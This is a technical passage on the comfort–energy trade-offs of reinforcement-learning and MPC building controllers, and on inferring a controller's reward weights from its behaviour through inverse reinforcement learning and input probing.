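An operator might accept TD3 when judging it by degree-hours but would reject it when judging it by hours out of range. In the hot climate, the temperature under TD3 was out of range 14.9% of the time, but it never exceeded the upper limit of 27 °C by more than 0.7 °C and never fell below the lower limit. Excursions of that size may not matter if 27 °C is a recommendation, as it is in the ASHRAE guidance behind the range, but the count of hours is the right measure if a warranty or safety rule makes it a strict limit. Manjavacas and colleagues suggest the more cautious controllers for buildings that must stay in range.

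Time out of range can also make a controller look better than it is. In *On the Joint Control of Multiple Building Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Baasch and colleagues (2021) trained three algorithms to control heating, cooling and window blinds in a simulated office in Pittsburgh. They gave energy, thermal comfort and visual comfort weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 in every combination, making 64 settings. They discarded any controller that broke the thermal comfort limit more than 10% of the time, then chose the remaining one that used the least energy. This selection rule also sets priorities, because comfort stops counting once a controller meets the 10% ceiling.

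In July, with separately adjustable blinds and lights that dimmed automatically, PPO used 31.8% less energy than the rule-based controller. The share of time outside the comfort limit rose from 1.0% to 8.0%, still under the ceiling. But the average absolute predicted mean vote was 0.59, above the limit of 0.5. If both figures cover the same hours, it must have averaged at least 1.6 during the violations, on a scale that ends at 3. PPO's violations were rarer than TD3's in the data centre but, by this estimate, far more severe.

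Some studies divide comfort by energy to get a single efficiency score. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, compared three learners on data from 14 people who wore sensors and reported whether they wanted to be warmer, cooler or neither. A separate model for each person predicted the probability that they would want no change, and this probability served as the comfort score. In one of the three sets of inputs, the results were as follows:

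| Learner | Comfort score | Average intervention | Comfort per unit of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | 0.700 | 3.34 | 0.210 |
| Q-learning | 0.668 | 2.63 | 0.254 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.678 | 3.34 | 0.203 |

The contextual bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, has the best comfort and the highest total reward. Q-learning, which also considers later rewards, has the most comfort per unit of intervention. The same reversal occurs with the other two sets of inputs.

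The ratio is a poor guide to priorities because it includes comfort that people would have had without intervention. Q-learning chose "no change" 98% of the time, and its actions agreed with people's recorded preferences no better than chance. The comfort gained per unit of extra intervention is more useful. Moving from Q-learning to the bandit adds 0.032 to the comfort score and 0.71 units of intervention, a gain of 0.045 per unit, which is less than a fifth of the average ratio.

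The study also has two weaknesses as a comparison of algorithms. First, Ihianle and colleagues tried the bandit with comfort-weighted, balanced and energy-weighted rewards and reported the comfort-weighted version because it earned the most reward, so part of its lead in comfort may come from its weights. Second, they had no energy measurements, so they used the average size of the temperature changes that the controller recommends. The published averages can't include the steps with no change. No single change exceeds 5 units, so including those steps would give a learner that acts 2% of the time an average of at most about 0.1, which is below its published figure. If the averages cover only the steps with a change, they ignore how often each learner acts, and the table understates Q-learning's advantage in intervention.

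### Why the same reward gives different trade-offs

TD3's discount factor may be one reason for its behaviour in the data centre. The weights that a discount factor γ gives to successive steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps ahead the controller takes into account. TD3 used 0.9 and SAC used 0.99, which with 15-minute steps gives horizons of about 2.5 hours and 25 hours. A controller with a short horizon might let the temperature drift to the limit because it gives little weight to the heat that builds up later.

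This explanation is untested, and the closest evidence is mildly against it. Manjavacas and colleagues also tried SAC with a discount factor of 0.9 and all other settings unchanged, and found similar performance. However, they don't report power and comfort separately for those trials, and two controllers with similar rewards can still trade power against comfort differently.

The result could also be due to luck, because all their runs used the same random seed, 42. The 20 evaluation years vary the weather but reuse the same trained network, so the small spread in the results doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. TD3 beat the rule-based controller by wider margins in the other two climates (0.021 and 0.066, against 0.005 here), so its lead in reward is probably real. But the amount of discomfort that comes with that lead could easily change with another seed.

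General labels for algorithms are not very reliable either. In the data centre and the Moroccan houses, PPO used more energy than SAC and stayed in range more of the time, which fits its reputation for caution. But in the cool-climate office, PPO used more power than SAC (3,315 W against 3,161 W) and was also out of range more often (33.0% against 28.3%). Zhang and colleagues found that PPO's summer results varied far more across the 64 weight settings than those of the other two algorithms.

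Their grid could also help separate the effect of the weights from training noise. Four of the 64 settings give all three aims the same weight (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 each), so they represent the same trade-off at different reward scales. Any difference between those four controllers must come from training noise or from the algorithm's sensitivity to reward scale.

The inputs a controller receives also matter. In *Advanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control in Residential Buildings*, Demirel, Ekin and colleagues trained four algorithms on one reward that combines comfort and electricity cost, and varied only the inputs. One of them, SAC, ranked third with three of the four sets of inputs and first with the other. For another, A2C, adding the time of day to the basic inputs reduced the total reward from 234 to 142. The study reports only that total, so a reader can't tell whether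 the loss came from comfort or electricity cost. Several of the other differences are small compared with their confidence intervals.

Liebeskind and colleagues, by contrast, found that the algorithm hardly mattered. At the highest weight in their sweep, SAC, DDPG and MPC differed by at most 2% in energy use, and the three trade-off curves lay close together. The likely reason is that they tuned every algorithm at every weight, searching 128 combinations of training settings each time, which few other teams do. Much of the disagreement between algorithms in other studies may therefore come from incomplete training. But Liebeskind and colleagues tested only one single-zone house and left out PPO, the algorithm that varied most in Pittsburgh.

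### The same weight in another building

A weight chosen in one building can produce different priorities in another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested this with MPC on simulated commercial buildings from a NeurIPS competition. They set the temperature weight using 30 training scenarios, then tested on 48 unseen buildings. In the table, lower is better, and penalties are in thousandths of a point per step.

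| Price of a degree, per zone | Training: comfort penalty | Training: energy and carbon | Unseen: comfort penalty | Unseen: energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 W | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| 10,000 W | 0.16 | 8.32 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| 3,000 W | 1.04 | 8.10 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| 1,000 W | 137.5 | 4.64 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

In the training buildings, comfort hardly changes until its weight falls below 10,000 W per degree, and it collapses between 3,000 and 1,000 W per degree. The threshold is what economists call a shadow price, which here is the extra power needed to improve comfort by one degree. The controller maintains comfort only when the weight exceeds this threshold, which depends on the building and the climate. At 3,000 W per degree, the controller still mostly protects comfort in the training buildings but sacrifices it in almost every unseen one.

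Even the weight that did best in the training buildings, 10,000 W, gave a total score 3.9% worse than a hard limit in the unseen buildings. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix and no different in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. An average over all 48 buildings would hide the worse result for people in Phoenix. These controllers planned only one five-minute step ahead, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to learned policies.

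Giving an objective a high enough weight may not be sufficient for a learned policy to meet it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the competition's score weights comfort at about four times its shadow price in the training buildings, yet PPO trained directly on that score failed to learn to keep the rooms in range. A version that raised the comfort penalty during training did better in the long run, though the longest comparison used two runs per method.

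Small choices in the formula also change the effect of a weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) still uses *Sinergym*'s weighted reward but averages discomfort over the zones, whereas the Moroccan reward sums it. In an eight-zone building with the same constants, averaging cuts the penalty for each degree of discomfort in any one zone to an eighth of what it would be under summing.

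### One policy for all the weights

One SAC run took Zhang and colleagues 38 hours, so a sweep of 64 runs, one after another, would take more than three months. Researchers therefore often compare controllers using a single weight for each. *ThermoLLM* (2026), for example, plots five building controllers in six combinations of climate and season. Its proposed controller, which is based on a language model, is on the Pareto front in all six, and in five it beats the PPO controller on both energy use and comfort violations. But with only one point per controller, the plot doesn't show whether PPO with a different weight would have done as well.

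Multi-objective reinforcement learning can produce the whole trade-off curve with less computation than retraining the controller for each set of weights. The simulator returns a separate score for each aim, and the algorithm learns a set of policies, or one adjustable policy, that covers many trade-offs. *BEAVER* (2025) is a benchmark of this kind for buildings. It scores comfort and energy cost separately and tests whether the learned trade-offs hold up when the climate or the building's thermal behaviour changes. The fixed weights in the NeurIPS buildings failed under such changes.

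The adjustable version is more developed in robotics. *PCHC* (2026) trains a single policy for a humanoid robot that has to walk and get up after a fall. During training, the algorithm draws the weights at random and feeds them to the policy along with the robot's observations, so the policy learns to act differently for different weights. To check whether this flexibility reduces performance, the researchers also trained separate policies at fixed weights. They report that the adjustable policy performed as well as these.

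They also measured hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the policies on the front dominate, to see how much of the trade-off the policy covers. For getting up after a fall, a component that routes the weights through the network raised the hypervolume from 306 to 314. A high hypervolume doesn't guarantee that the policy responds properly at every setting, so an auditor still needs to test the settings people will use.

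If a building used such a policy, an auditor could run a full sweep in simulation without retraining. But the operator could change the controller's priorities at any time by changing one input, so auditing the network alone would not establish how the controller treats the building's occupants. The auditor would also need a log of the weights the operator actually set.

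## What behaviour can and cannot reveal in theory

An auditor who has neither the reward formula nor a developer willing to retrain the controller must infer the reward from the controller's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding which reward functions would explain a policy, given the policy and a model of how the system responds to it. The engineer Rudolf Kalman posed an early version in 1964, asking whether the cost function behind an optimal control rule can be inferred from the rule.

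A weight is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Some weights are not identifiable, and a longer log of the same kind won't determine them. A room with one heater is enough to show both cases.

### One room and one heater

Let x be the gap between the room temperature and its target, in °C, and let u be the heating power in kW, with negative values for cooling. At each step the gap changes to

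x' = x + b·u

where b is the number of degrees that one kilowatt adds in one step. The step costs q·x² + r·u², so q is the price of discomfort and r the price of energy. A controller that minimises the total cost of all future steps follows a simple rule, u = −K·x, and an auditor can read K straight from a log by dividing the power by the gap.

To get from K to the prices, write the lowest possible future cost from a gap x as P·x². It has to satisfy

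P·x² = min over u of [q·x² + r·u² + P·(x + b·u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

K = b·P / (r + b²·P), and therefore P = r·K / (b·(1 − b·K))

Putting u = −K·x back into the first equation gives

P = q + r·K² + P·(1 − b·K)²

and substituting for P leaves

q/r = K² / (1 − b·K)

Suppose b = 1 and the log shows K = 0.618. Then K² and 1 − K are both about 0.382, so the ratio of q to r is 1, and a one-degree gap carries the same penalty as one kilowatt. If the designer doubled both q and r, the penalty for every option would double, but the best option would be the same and K would still be 0.618. Behaviour can therefore reveal the ratio of the weights but never their size. This matters little for an audit, because the ratio determines how the controller trades temperature against power.

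The ratio is harder to measure for a controller that strongly favours comfort. With b = 1, a K of 0.90 implies a ratio of 8.1 and a K of 0.95 implies 18, so a small error in measuring K can double the apparent priority. The same effect appeared in reverse in the weight sweep by Liebeskind and colleagues, where even large changes to a high comfort weight had little effect on energy use.

### How much the answer depends on the model

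The calculation assumed that the auditor knows the building, how far ahead the controller plans, and which terms the cost contains. The table shows what the same K of 0.618 implies if one of these assumptions changes.

| What the auditor assumes | Implied q/r |
|---|---|
| b = 1, no discounting, unlimited planning | 1.00 |
| Heater half as strong (b = 0.5) | 0.55 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 per step | 1.18 |
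| Planning one step ahead, scored on the next temperature | 1.62 |
| An extra cost term, r·x·u | 0.50 |
| Heater half as strong, and the gap shrinks by 31% a step unaided | 2.38 |

If b is 0.5 but the auditor believes it is 1, the audit will overstate the priority on comfort by about 80%. An auditor with a wrong model of the building will infer the wrong priority even from a perfect record of behaviour.

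The extra term in the fifth row is negative whenever the controller pushes the temperature back towards the target, so it works as a bonus for corrective action. The CSIRO reward by Wang and colleagues similarly gives a higher score for heating a cold room harder. With the bonus, half the weight on discomfort is enough to produce the same behaviour.

The last row is the hardest case, because its log would look exactly like the first row's. In both buildings, the gap at each step is 0.382 times the previous gap, and the power is always −0.618 times the gap. Because the power never departs from this rule, an auditor can't separate the heater's effect from the room's own drift. The auditor would need some steps in which the heater did something else, for example during a manual override.

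Developers can supply some of the missing facts, such as the discount factor, the time step and the training algorithm. These are ordinary settings, and an auditor should ask for them even if the developer won't release the reward. Researchers who apply IRL to people can't look up the equivalent facts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong, as it nearly always is for human behaviour. It cites experiments in which a wrong link led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the link became more accurate.

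Learning the reward and the link between reward and behaviour together from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate point to earlier proofs that this approach always admits degenerate solutions. Zone 6 in the Moroccan houses shows why, because its overheating alone is explained equally well by a low weight on the zone or by poor anticipation. Ziadi and colleagues could favour poor anticipation because they had written the reward themselves.

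### Rewards that produce the same policy

The heater example had only two unknown values, but many more explanations fit the behaviour if the auditor allows any reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same in systems with a finite number of states and actions.

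Potential shaping changes the reward but provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ of the state and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is five times the indoor temperature. The added term is higher when the room warms than when it cools, so someone reading the formula might think the controller strongly prioritises warmth. But over a whole run the discounted terms sum to −Φ(starting state), because each later temperature is added once and subtracted once with the same weight. The controller can't influence the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

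A second change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If opening a valve leads to 20 °C or 21 °C with equal probability, a reward of −1 for each result has the same effect on behaviour as 9 for 20 °C and −11 for 21 °C.

How else the reward can change without affecting behaviour depends on whether the controller's choices include some randomness. If the controller always takes the best action, its behaviour fits a very large set of rewards, since any reward that makes the same actions best in every state will do. Behaviour reveals more about the reward if the controller has a known amount of randomness. Suppose it picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. If heating is worth 1 point more than staying off, it will heat 73% of the time, and if heating is worth 3 points more, 95% of the time.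 An observer can therefore work out from the frequencies how much better one action is, as well as which one is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such controllers, only the two changes described above leave behaviour the same.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains policies with this kind of randomness, but developers often switch it off when they deploy the controller, so the deployment logs don't contain the evidence.

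Even with the randomness, a good deal stays hidden. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact formula for the rewards that fit. They assume that the agent maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. For an observed policy π, pick any function v of the state. The reward

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v over the next states)

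then produces exactly that policy, and v is the total future value under that reward. In words, the auditor can't tell whether the controller takes an action because it pays now or because it leads somewhere valuable.

With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 4 independent probabilities per state, or 40 in total, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward. Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test of this size with a randomly generated reward. Their fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed clearly from the true reward.

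The heater calculation gave a single answer because it allowed only two terms, x² and u². Cao and colleagues also allow a product term like the one in the table, and then every quadratic reward along a line fits the same controller. Restricting the form of the reward is reasonable when a design document lists the terms. Without one, the restriction is a guess, and the auditor should say so in the report.

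SAC and TD3 also train a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The critic contains information that no log of behaviour can supply, because Skalse and colleagues show that these long-run values determine the average reward of every action, given the discount factor and a model of the system. The controller runs without the critic, so an auditor would have to request it from the developer. The auditor would also have to treat the results as approximate, since the critic only estimates the values.

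### Situations without a conflict

On a spring afternoon at 23 °C, leaving the heating off uses no power and causes no discomfort, so it is the best choice under the standard building reward whether the comfort weight is 0.01 or 0.99. When one action is best for every aim, it is best under any weights, so a record containing only such moments is compatible with all possible weights. The same is true of the heater rule at x = 0, where the power is zero whatever K is.

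A very cold night can be almost as uninformative. If the heater runs at full power and the room is still too cold, the weight on comfort was high enough to justify full power, but we can't infer an upper limit on that weight from the log.

An action gives information about the weights when it sacrifices one aim for another. If we ignore effects on later steps, a controller that uses an extra 3,000 W to remove half a degree of discomfort must value a degree at 6,000 W or more. If it leaves the room cold on another day, when removing the same half degree would take 6,000 W, it values a degree at no more than 12,000 W. With the older Sinergym constants (λP = 0.0001, λC = 1), the comfort weight w therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.545. These two observations narrow the range more than a whole spring of mild afternoons, when comfort and energy use rarely conflict. The range in watts per degree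 is valid even if the auditor doesn't know the constants.

When two aims usually favour the same action, an auditor cannot tell from that action alone whether the controller has both. A slow fan is quieter than a fast one and uses less power, so a controller that runs the fan slowly all night may have no term for noise in its objective. To find out, the auditor needs a night when running the fan fast would lower the bill, for instance because electricity is cheap until morning.

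*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates the same point with mazes. An agent on a grid always walks to a square x and stays there. Its paths are consistent with x being the only square with a reward, but also with a second square, y, having a smaller one. Rearranging the walls shows that y does have value. In a further maze, the agent chooses y over x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, which the paper uses in its simulations, y must then be worth at least about a fifth of x (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

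Logs also cover only the situations that occurred. Skalse and colleagues show that if a controller always takes the best action, its behaviour puts almost no constraint on the reward in states it never visits. The only limit is that the reward there can't be high enough to make visiting those states the better choice. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing from a mild year's log about the controller's priorities in a heatwave.

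### A second environment

If behaviour in one environment is consistent with several rewards, behaviour in a second may distinguish them. The table gives two explanations of K = 0.618: equal weights with no bonus, or half the weight on discomfort with a bonus for corrective action. In a building where b is 0.5, the best controller has K = 0.78 under the first reward and K = 0.67 under the second, so a log from that building would show which explanation is right.

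Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two policies that are optimal for the same reward, under two discount factors or in two environments, determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as the environments differ enough. Roughly, the actions must have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. The proof again assumes a known amount of randomness, which is why it also recovers the reward's scale. In their numerical test, using a policy trained with a discount factor of 0.25 alongside the original one at 0.95 recovered the reward, apart from the constant and small numerical errors. They warn that if the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

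The theorem requires a policy that is optimal in each environment, which is a serious problem for audits because a finished network doesn't re-optimise when someone installs it elsewhere. In the building with b = 0.5, the old network would still use K = 0.618. An auditor who assumed that it had adapted would calculate a ratio of 0.55 and conclude that the priority on comfort had nearly halved, even though nothing in the software had changed.

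How an auditor can vary the environment depends on the controller. For MPC, changing its model of the building is enough. A learned policy has to be retrained, unless the auditor keeps to conditions that occurred in its training and that it can observe, such as different weather or electricity prices.

A developer could also retrain the controller at a second discount factor and hand over both policies. This would in effect disclose the reward, so a developer who wants to keep the reward secret is unlikely to agree. The method is more useful for checking a reward formula that the developer has already disclosed.

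An auditor who can choose the environments freely needs only a few. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in each one and that the reward depends only on the state. Their method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For each other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty for every state at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

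Nobody can rearrange a building that freely, but the same search works with anything the auditor can adjust. For example, if the controller receives the electricity price as an input, the auditor could raise the price until the controller stops heating, which would put bounds on its exchange rate in the same way.

When the choice of environments is restricted, Amin and Singh suggest picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards at each step. They tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best result from any single maze was off by more than 5, half the full scale, on at least one square.

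A reward inferred in one building can also fail in another. In the earlier example, the valve leads to 20 °C or 21 °C with equal probability, so rewards of −1 and −1 can't be distinguished from 9 and −11. If the probabilities in another building are 90% and 10%, the first pair averages −1 and the second averages 7. Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the two environments respond differently. This result depends on letting the reward vary freely with the outcome of each action. An auditor who knows that discomfort is the number of degrees outside a fixed range can rule out most of the strange alternatives.

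### Controllers that replan at every step

At each step, MPC computes a whole plan, carries out the first action and discards the rest, so the auditor's log contains only first actions. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (September 2026) analyse this case for linear systems with quadratic costs in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*. They assume the auditor knows the dynamics and how many steps ahead the controller plans.

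The controller's rule is then a fixed table of gains plus an offset for each control, so at most as many unknowns can be determined from a log as the rule has numbers. With n measured states and m controls, the limit is m·(n + 1), or m·n if the cost has no linear terms. In the one-room example, n and m are both 1, and exactly one number can be determined, the ratio q/r.

In a building with eight zones, each with one temperature and one heater, the rule has 64 gains. A general quadratic cost, in which the zones can interact, has 71 unknowns after fixing the scale, so even a perfect log can't determine it. If the cost has only separate comfort and energy weights for each zone, the number of unknowns falls to 15. This passes the counting test, but doesn't guarantee that the log will determine the weights.

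A long log can contain little more information than a few suitable readings. Jin and colleagues prove that an observation gives no new information if its state is a weighted combination of earlier states, with weights that add up to 1. For one room, without noise, readings at two different temperatures contain as much information as a year of 52,560 steps. Eight zones need nine suitable readings. Repeated readings help average out measurement noise, and the linear theory leaves out the way real rules become nonlinear at the edges of the comfort range and at the heater's limits. Still, an auditor who can choose the test conditions should look for ones unlike those already on record.

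Their result on linear costs concerns a question that occupants often ask: is the room cool because the controller is aiming for a low temperature, or because it is saving energy? Consider a controller with b = 1 that plans one step ahead. If x is now the actual temperature, c the target and p a charge per unit of heating, it minimises

½·(x' − c)² + ½·u² + p·u

and the best action is u = −(x − c + p)/2. Only the difference c − p matters. A controller with a target of 22 °C and a charge of 1 behaves exactly like one with a target of 21 °C and no charge, at every temperature. Jin and colleagues show that targets and charges of this kind are never jointly identifiable, however far ahead the controller plans. One exact reading reveals all there is to learn, and further readings add nothing. The auditor has to get the target from a document or a settings screen.

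A wrong cost function can still predict behaviour well. Every cost function that reproduces the observed actions also gives the right action in any state that combines the observed states. In other states, the error in the predicted action grows at most in proportion to the distance from those combinations. In a numerical test, Jin and colleagues inferred the state costs of a small system from eight observations. The system had three unknown costs and a control rule with two gains, so by their limit the costs were not identifiable. The inferred costs were somewhat off.

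They then shortened the planning horizon from 10 steps to 4 and predicted the controller's actions in 1,000 new states. The average error was 0.16 when they replanned with the inferred costs and 0.70 when they copied the old rule. This may be enough for an operator who only wants to know what the controller will do next, but accurate predictions do not prove that the inferred weights on comfort and energy are right.

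### Reporting the weights that fit

Most existing methods return a single reward from the set that fits the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is essentially arbitrary and that the methods do not estimate how much harm a wrong choice could do. They propose keeping the whole set and, for each practical question, choosing the answer whose worst error over the set is smallest. The size of that error shows whether the evidence is good enough to answer the question.

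The range of weights found earlier, 6,000 to 12,000 W per degree, equals 6 to 12 kWh per degree-hour. Controller A in the first section used 1,500 kWh more than controller B and avoided 750 degree-hours. A is therefore better by the equivalent of 3,000 kWh at a weight of 6, and 7,500 kWh at a weight of 12. Because A is better at every weight in the range, deciding which controller is better needs no further evidence. The midpoint, 5,250 kWh, is the safest single estimate of A's advantage, since it can be wrong by at most 2,250 kWh.

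The same range doesn't determine whether the controller's weights would favour a change that uses 9 kWh for each degree-hour it avoids. Reporting only the midpoint of the range, which is 9, would hide this. The auditor should say that the evidence is inconclusive, then look for a situation where the controller has to trade at about that rate.

Sometimes no weights fit the controller's behaviour. In the heater example, a controller with b·K above 1 overshoots the target at every step, and the formula for q/r gives a negative number. The TD3 controller that overcooled the New York office in summer is a practical example. When no weights fit, at least one assumption is wrong. The reward may contain another term, the model of the building may be inaccurate, or training may have failed. A program that always returns the closest fit would still produce a comfort weight for that office, so the auditor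 should check how well the weight reproduces the controller's actions before reporting it.

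## Testing a finished controller from outside

Unlike in the heater example, no set of weights exactly explains every action in a real log, because sensors drift, occupants override the thermostat, and the auditor's guess at the reward formula is never quite right. An auditor with only a log can look for the weights that fit it best. With a working copy of the software, the auditor can also change its inputs and watch what it does. Both methods can give answers that seem certain but are wrong, so it is worth trying them first on controllers whose weights are known.

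### Fitting weights to noisy decisions

Inverse optimisation treats each logged action as the solution to an optimisation problem, plus noise. The auditor writes down the problem with its weights left blank, then tries different sets of weights. For each set, the auditor computes the best action in every logged situation and averages the squared differences between the computed and logged actions. The estimate is the set of weights with the smallest average.

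Older methods measure something else, namely how badly each logged action violates the mathematical conditions for an optimum. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that two such methods can settle on wrong values however much data they receive. In one simulation the true parameter was 1, and the average errors over 100 repetitions were as follows:

| Method | 10 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
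|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap to the best action | 0.262 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Older method 1 | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.817 |
| Older method 2 | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.478 |

The best decision in that simulation almost always lay at one end of the permitted range, where the older methods do worst. Heating controllers also spend much of their time at a limit, with the heater either off or at full power, so the choice of method matters for them.

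The better method is slow because it searches a grid of trial values, which is practical for four or five weights at most. Aswani and colleagues also give a faster version that smooths the log first, but it requires a formula in which each weight multiplies its own term, as in the standard building reward.

They then applied the grid search to a thermostat in Sutardja Dai Hall, a building on the Berkeley campus where occupants set the temperature through a web application. The model says that people choose a setpoint x between 70 and 76 °F to minimise

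θ₁·(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)²

where u is the outdoor temperature. The first term represents saving energy, since 76 °F is the cheapest permitted setting for cooling. The second represents comfort, and assumes a preferred temperature that always differs from the outdoor one by a fixed amount, θ₂. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best setpoint, as long as it stays within the limits:

x = (76·θ₁ + θ₂ + u) / (1 + θ₁)

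The setpoint therefore rises by 1/(1 + θ₁) degrees for each degree the outdoor temperature rises. If the logged rise is a quarter of a degree, θ₁ is 3.

Aswani and colleagues fitted the model to up to 1,000 readings and tested it on 14,500 others. The mean squared error was 1.31, or about 1.1 °F in a typical prediction, compared with 2.22 and 2.21 for the older methods. When the model was fitted to only ten readings, the error was 1.37. They split the record at random, so neighbouring readings could fall on both sides of the split, which makes the test easier than predicting a new season.

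The result is good evidence that the model predicts setpoints, but weak evidence of what the occupants prioritise. Suppose that the occupants ignore energy, and that their preferred temperature rises by only a quarter of a degree for each degree of outdoor warming. Their setpoints would fit the model perfectly with θ₁ = 3, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that they care strongly about energy. The error comes from the assumed comfort term, so more readings from the same thermostat would not remove it.

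Finding the best action under each set of trial weights takes the most computation for a learned controller, because it can mean training a new controller for each set. Fitting the weights takes much less computation if the auditor can treat the controller as choosing from a short list of options.

### Fitting probabilities

Maximum-entropy IRL works with such a list. It assumes that lower-cost actions are exponentially more probable, as *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) summarises it. If option i has features fᵢ, such as its energy use and the discomfort it causes, and w holds the weights, then

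P(i) = exp(−w·fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w·fⱼ)

Suppose that a controller can either spend 3 kW on heating or let a room fall half a degree below the comfort range. The log-odds of heating, ln(P/(1 − P)), are then 0.5·w_C − 3·w_E, where w_C is the weight per degree and w_E the weight per kilowatt. If the log shows heating in 88% of such moments, the log-odds are 2. On colder days the same half degree takes 6 kW, and the controller heats only 27% of the time, for log-odds of −1. So

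0.5·w_C − 3·w_E = 2

0.5·w_C − 6·w_E = −1

which gives w_E = 1 and w_C = 10, or 10 kW per degree. With thousands of logged moments no weights satisfy every equation, so a program searches for those that make the whole set of logged choices most probable.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses this method to set the weights of a motion planner. At each moment the planner generates a set of candidate movements, and the researchers treat the one closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. They then choose the non-negative weights that maximise the average log-probability of those choices minus 0.001 times the squared size of the weights.

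These details would affect an audit. If the candidate list omits what the controller actually did, the nearest substitute may use a quite different amount of energy. The ban on negative weights rules out any quantity that the controller tends to increase. The features are also normalised, so the auditor has to convert the fitted weights back into watts and degrees before reading them as an exchange rate.

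The small penalty on the weights matters most for controllers with no randomness. If the controller in the example always heated for 3 kW and never for 6 kW, the log would give only the range found earlier, 6 to 12 kW per degree. The program would still print a single number, which would depend partly on the penalty.

A wrong assumption about planning can distort the results as much as a wrong formula. Jin and colleagues repeated their shorter-horizon test but fitted the logged actions incorrectly, as successive steps of one plan. The average prediction error was 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the correct version. With exact data, an auditor could notice the mistake because the incorrect version could not reproduce the logged actions. With 5% noise added to the actions, the errors were 0.18 for the incorrect version and 0.14 for the correct one, so the mistake would be much harder to notice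 in a noisy log.

Some newer work replaces the reward formula with a neural network. In adversarial IRL, one network learns to imitate the logged behaviour while another learns to tell the imitation from the original, and the second network supplies the reward. *HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained such a system on the decisions of a smart-home MPC controller, to produce a new controller that needs no hand-written reward or explicit thermal model. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a separate reward to each cluster of electricity consumers and acknowledges that several rewards could explain the same behaviour. A neural reward has no explicit comfort weight, so an auditor would have to probe it, for instance by adding a little discomfort,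 then a little energy use, and comparing how much each changes the reward.

### Changing one input

With a working copy of the controller, the auditor can hold every input fixed except one and record how the commands change.

The most useful of these tests is the price search mentioned earlier. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a common reward that multiplies power by the current electricity tariff and adds a penalty for discomfort. Suppose that avoiding one degree-hour of discomfort takes 4 kWh on a given day, and that the controller stops heating once the price passes €0.50 per kWh. This implies that it trades one degree-hour against about €2 of electricity. On a colder day, when the same comfort takes 8 kWh, it should stop at about €0.25 per kWh. If it doesn't, either the auditor has misjudged the energy needed or the controller doesn't trade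 comfort against money at a single rate. The auditor should raise the forecast prices along with the current one, because otherwise the controller may just postpone the heating.

A response to an input doesn't show that the controller gives weight to what the input measures. A well-trained controller in the Moroccan houses should respond to the number of people in a zone, even though its reward doesn't include that number, because people warm a room. Jang and colleagues use a reward that counts discomfort only when someone is present, which gives a controller a different reason to respond to occupancy.

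A winter test can distinguish the two kinds of controller. The auditor changes the occupancy input from four people to none and leaves every other input, including temperature, unchanged. A controller that uses occupancy only to predict heat should heat more, because it predicts less warmth from people's bodies. One that has learned that discomfort in an empty room has no penalty should heat less. In summer both would cool less, so the same test would not distinguish them.

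Invented inputs can also mislead the auditor. A network trained only on electricity prices up to €0.40 may respond unpredictably at €2, and an empty house at eight in the evening may also be missing from its training data. The auditor should get the training ranges from the developer where possible and treat responses to inputs outside them as evidence about robustness, not priorities.

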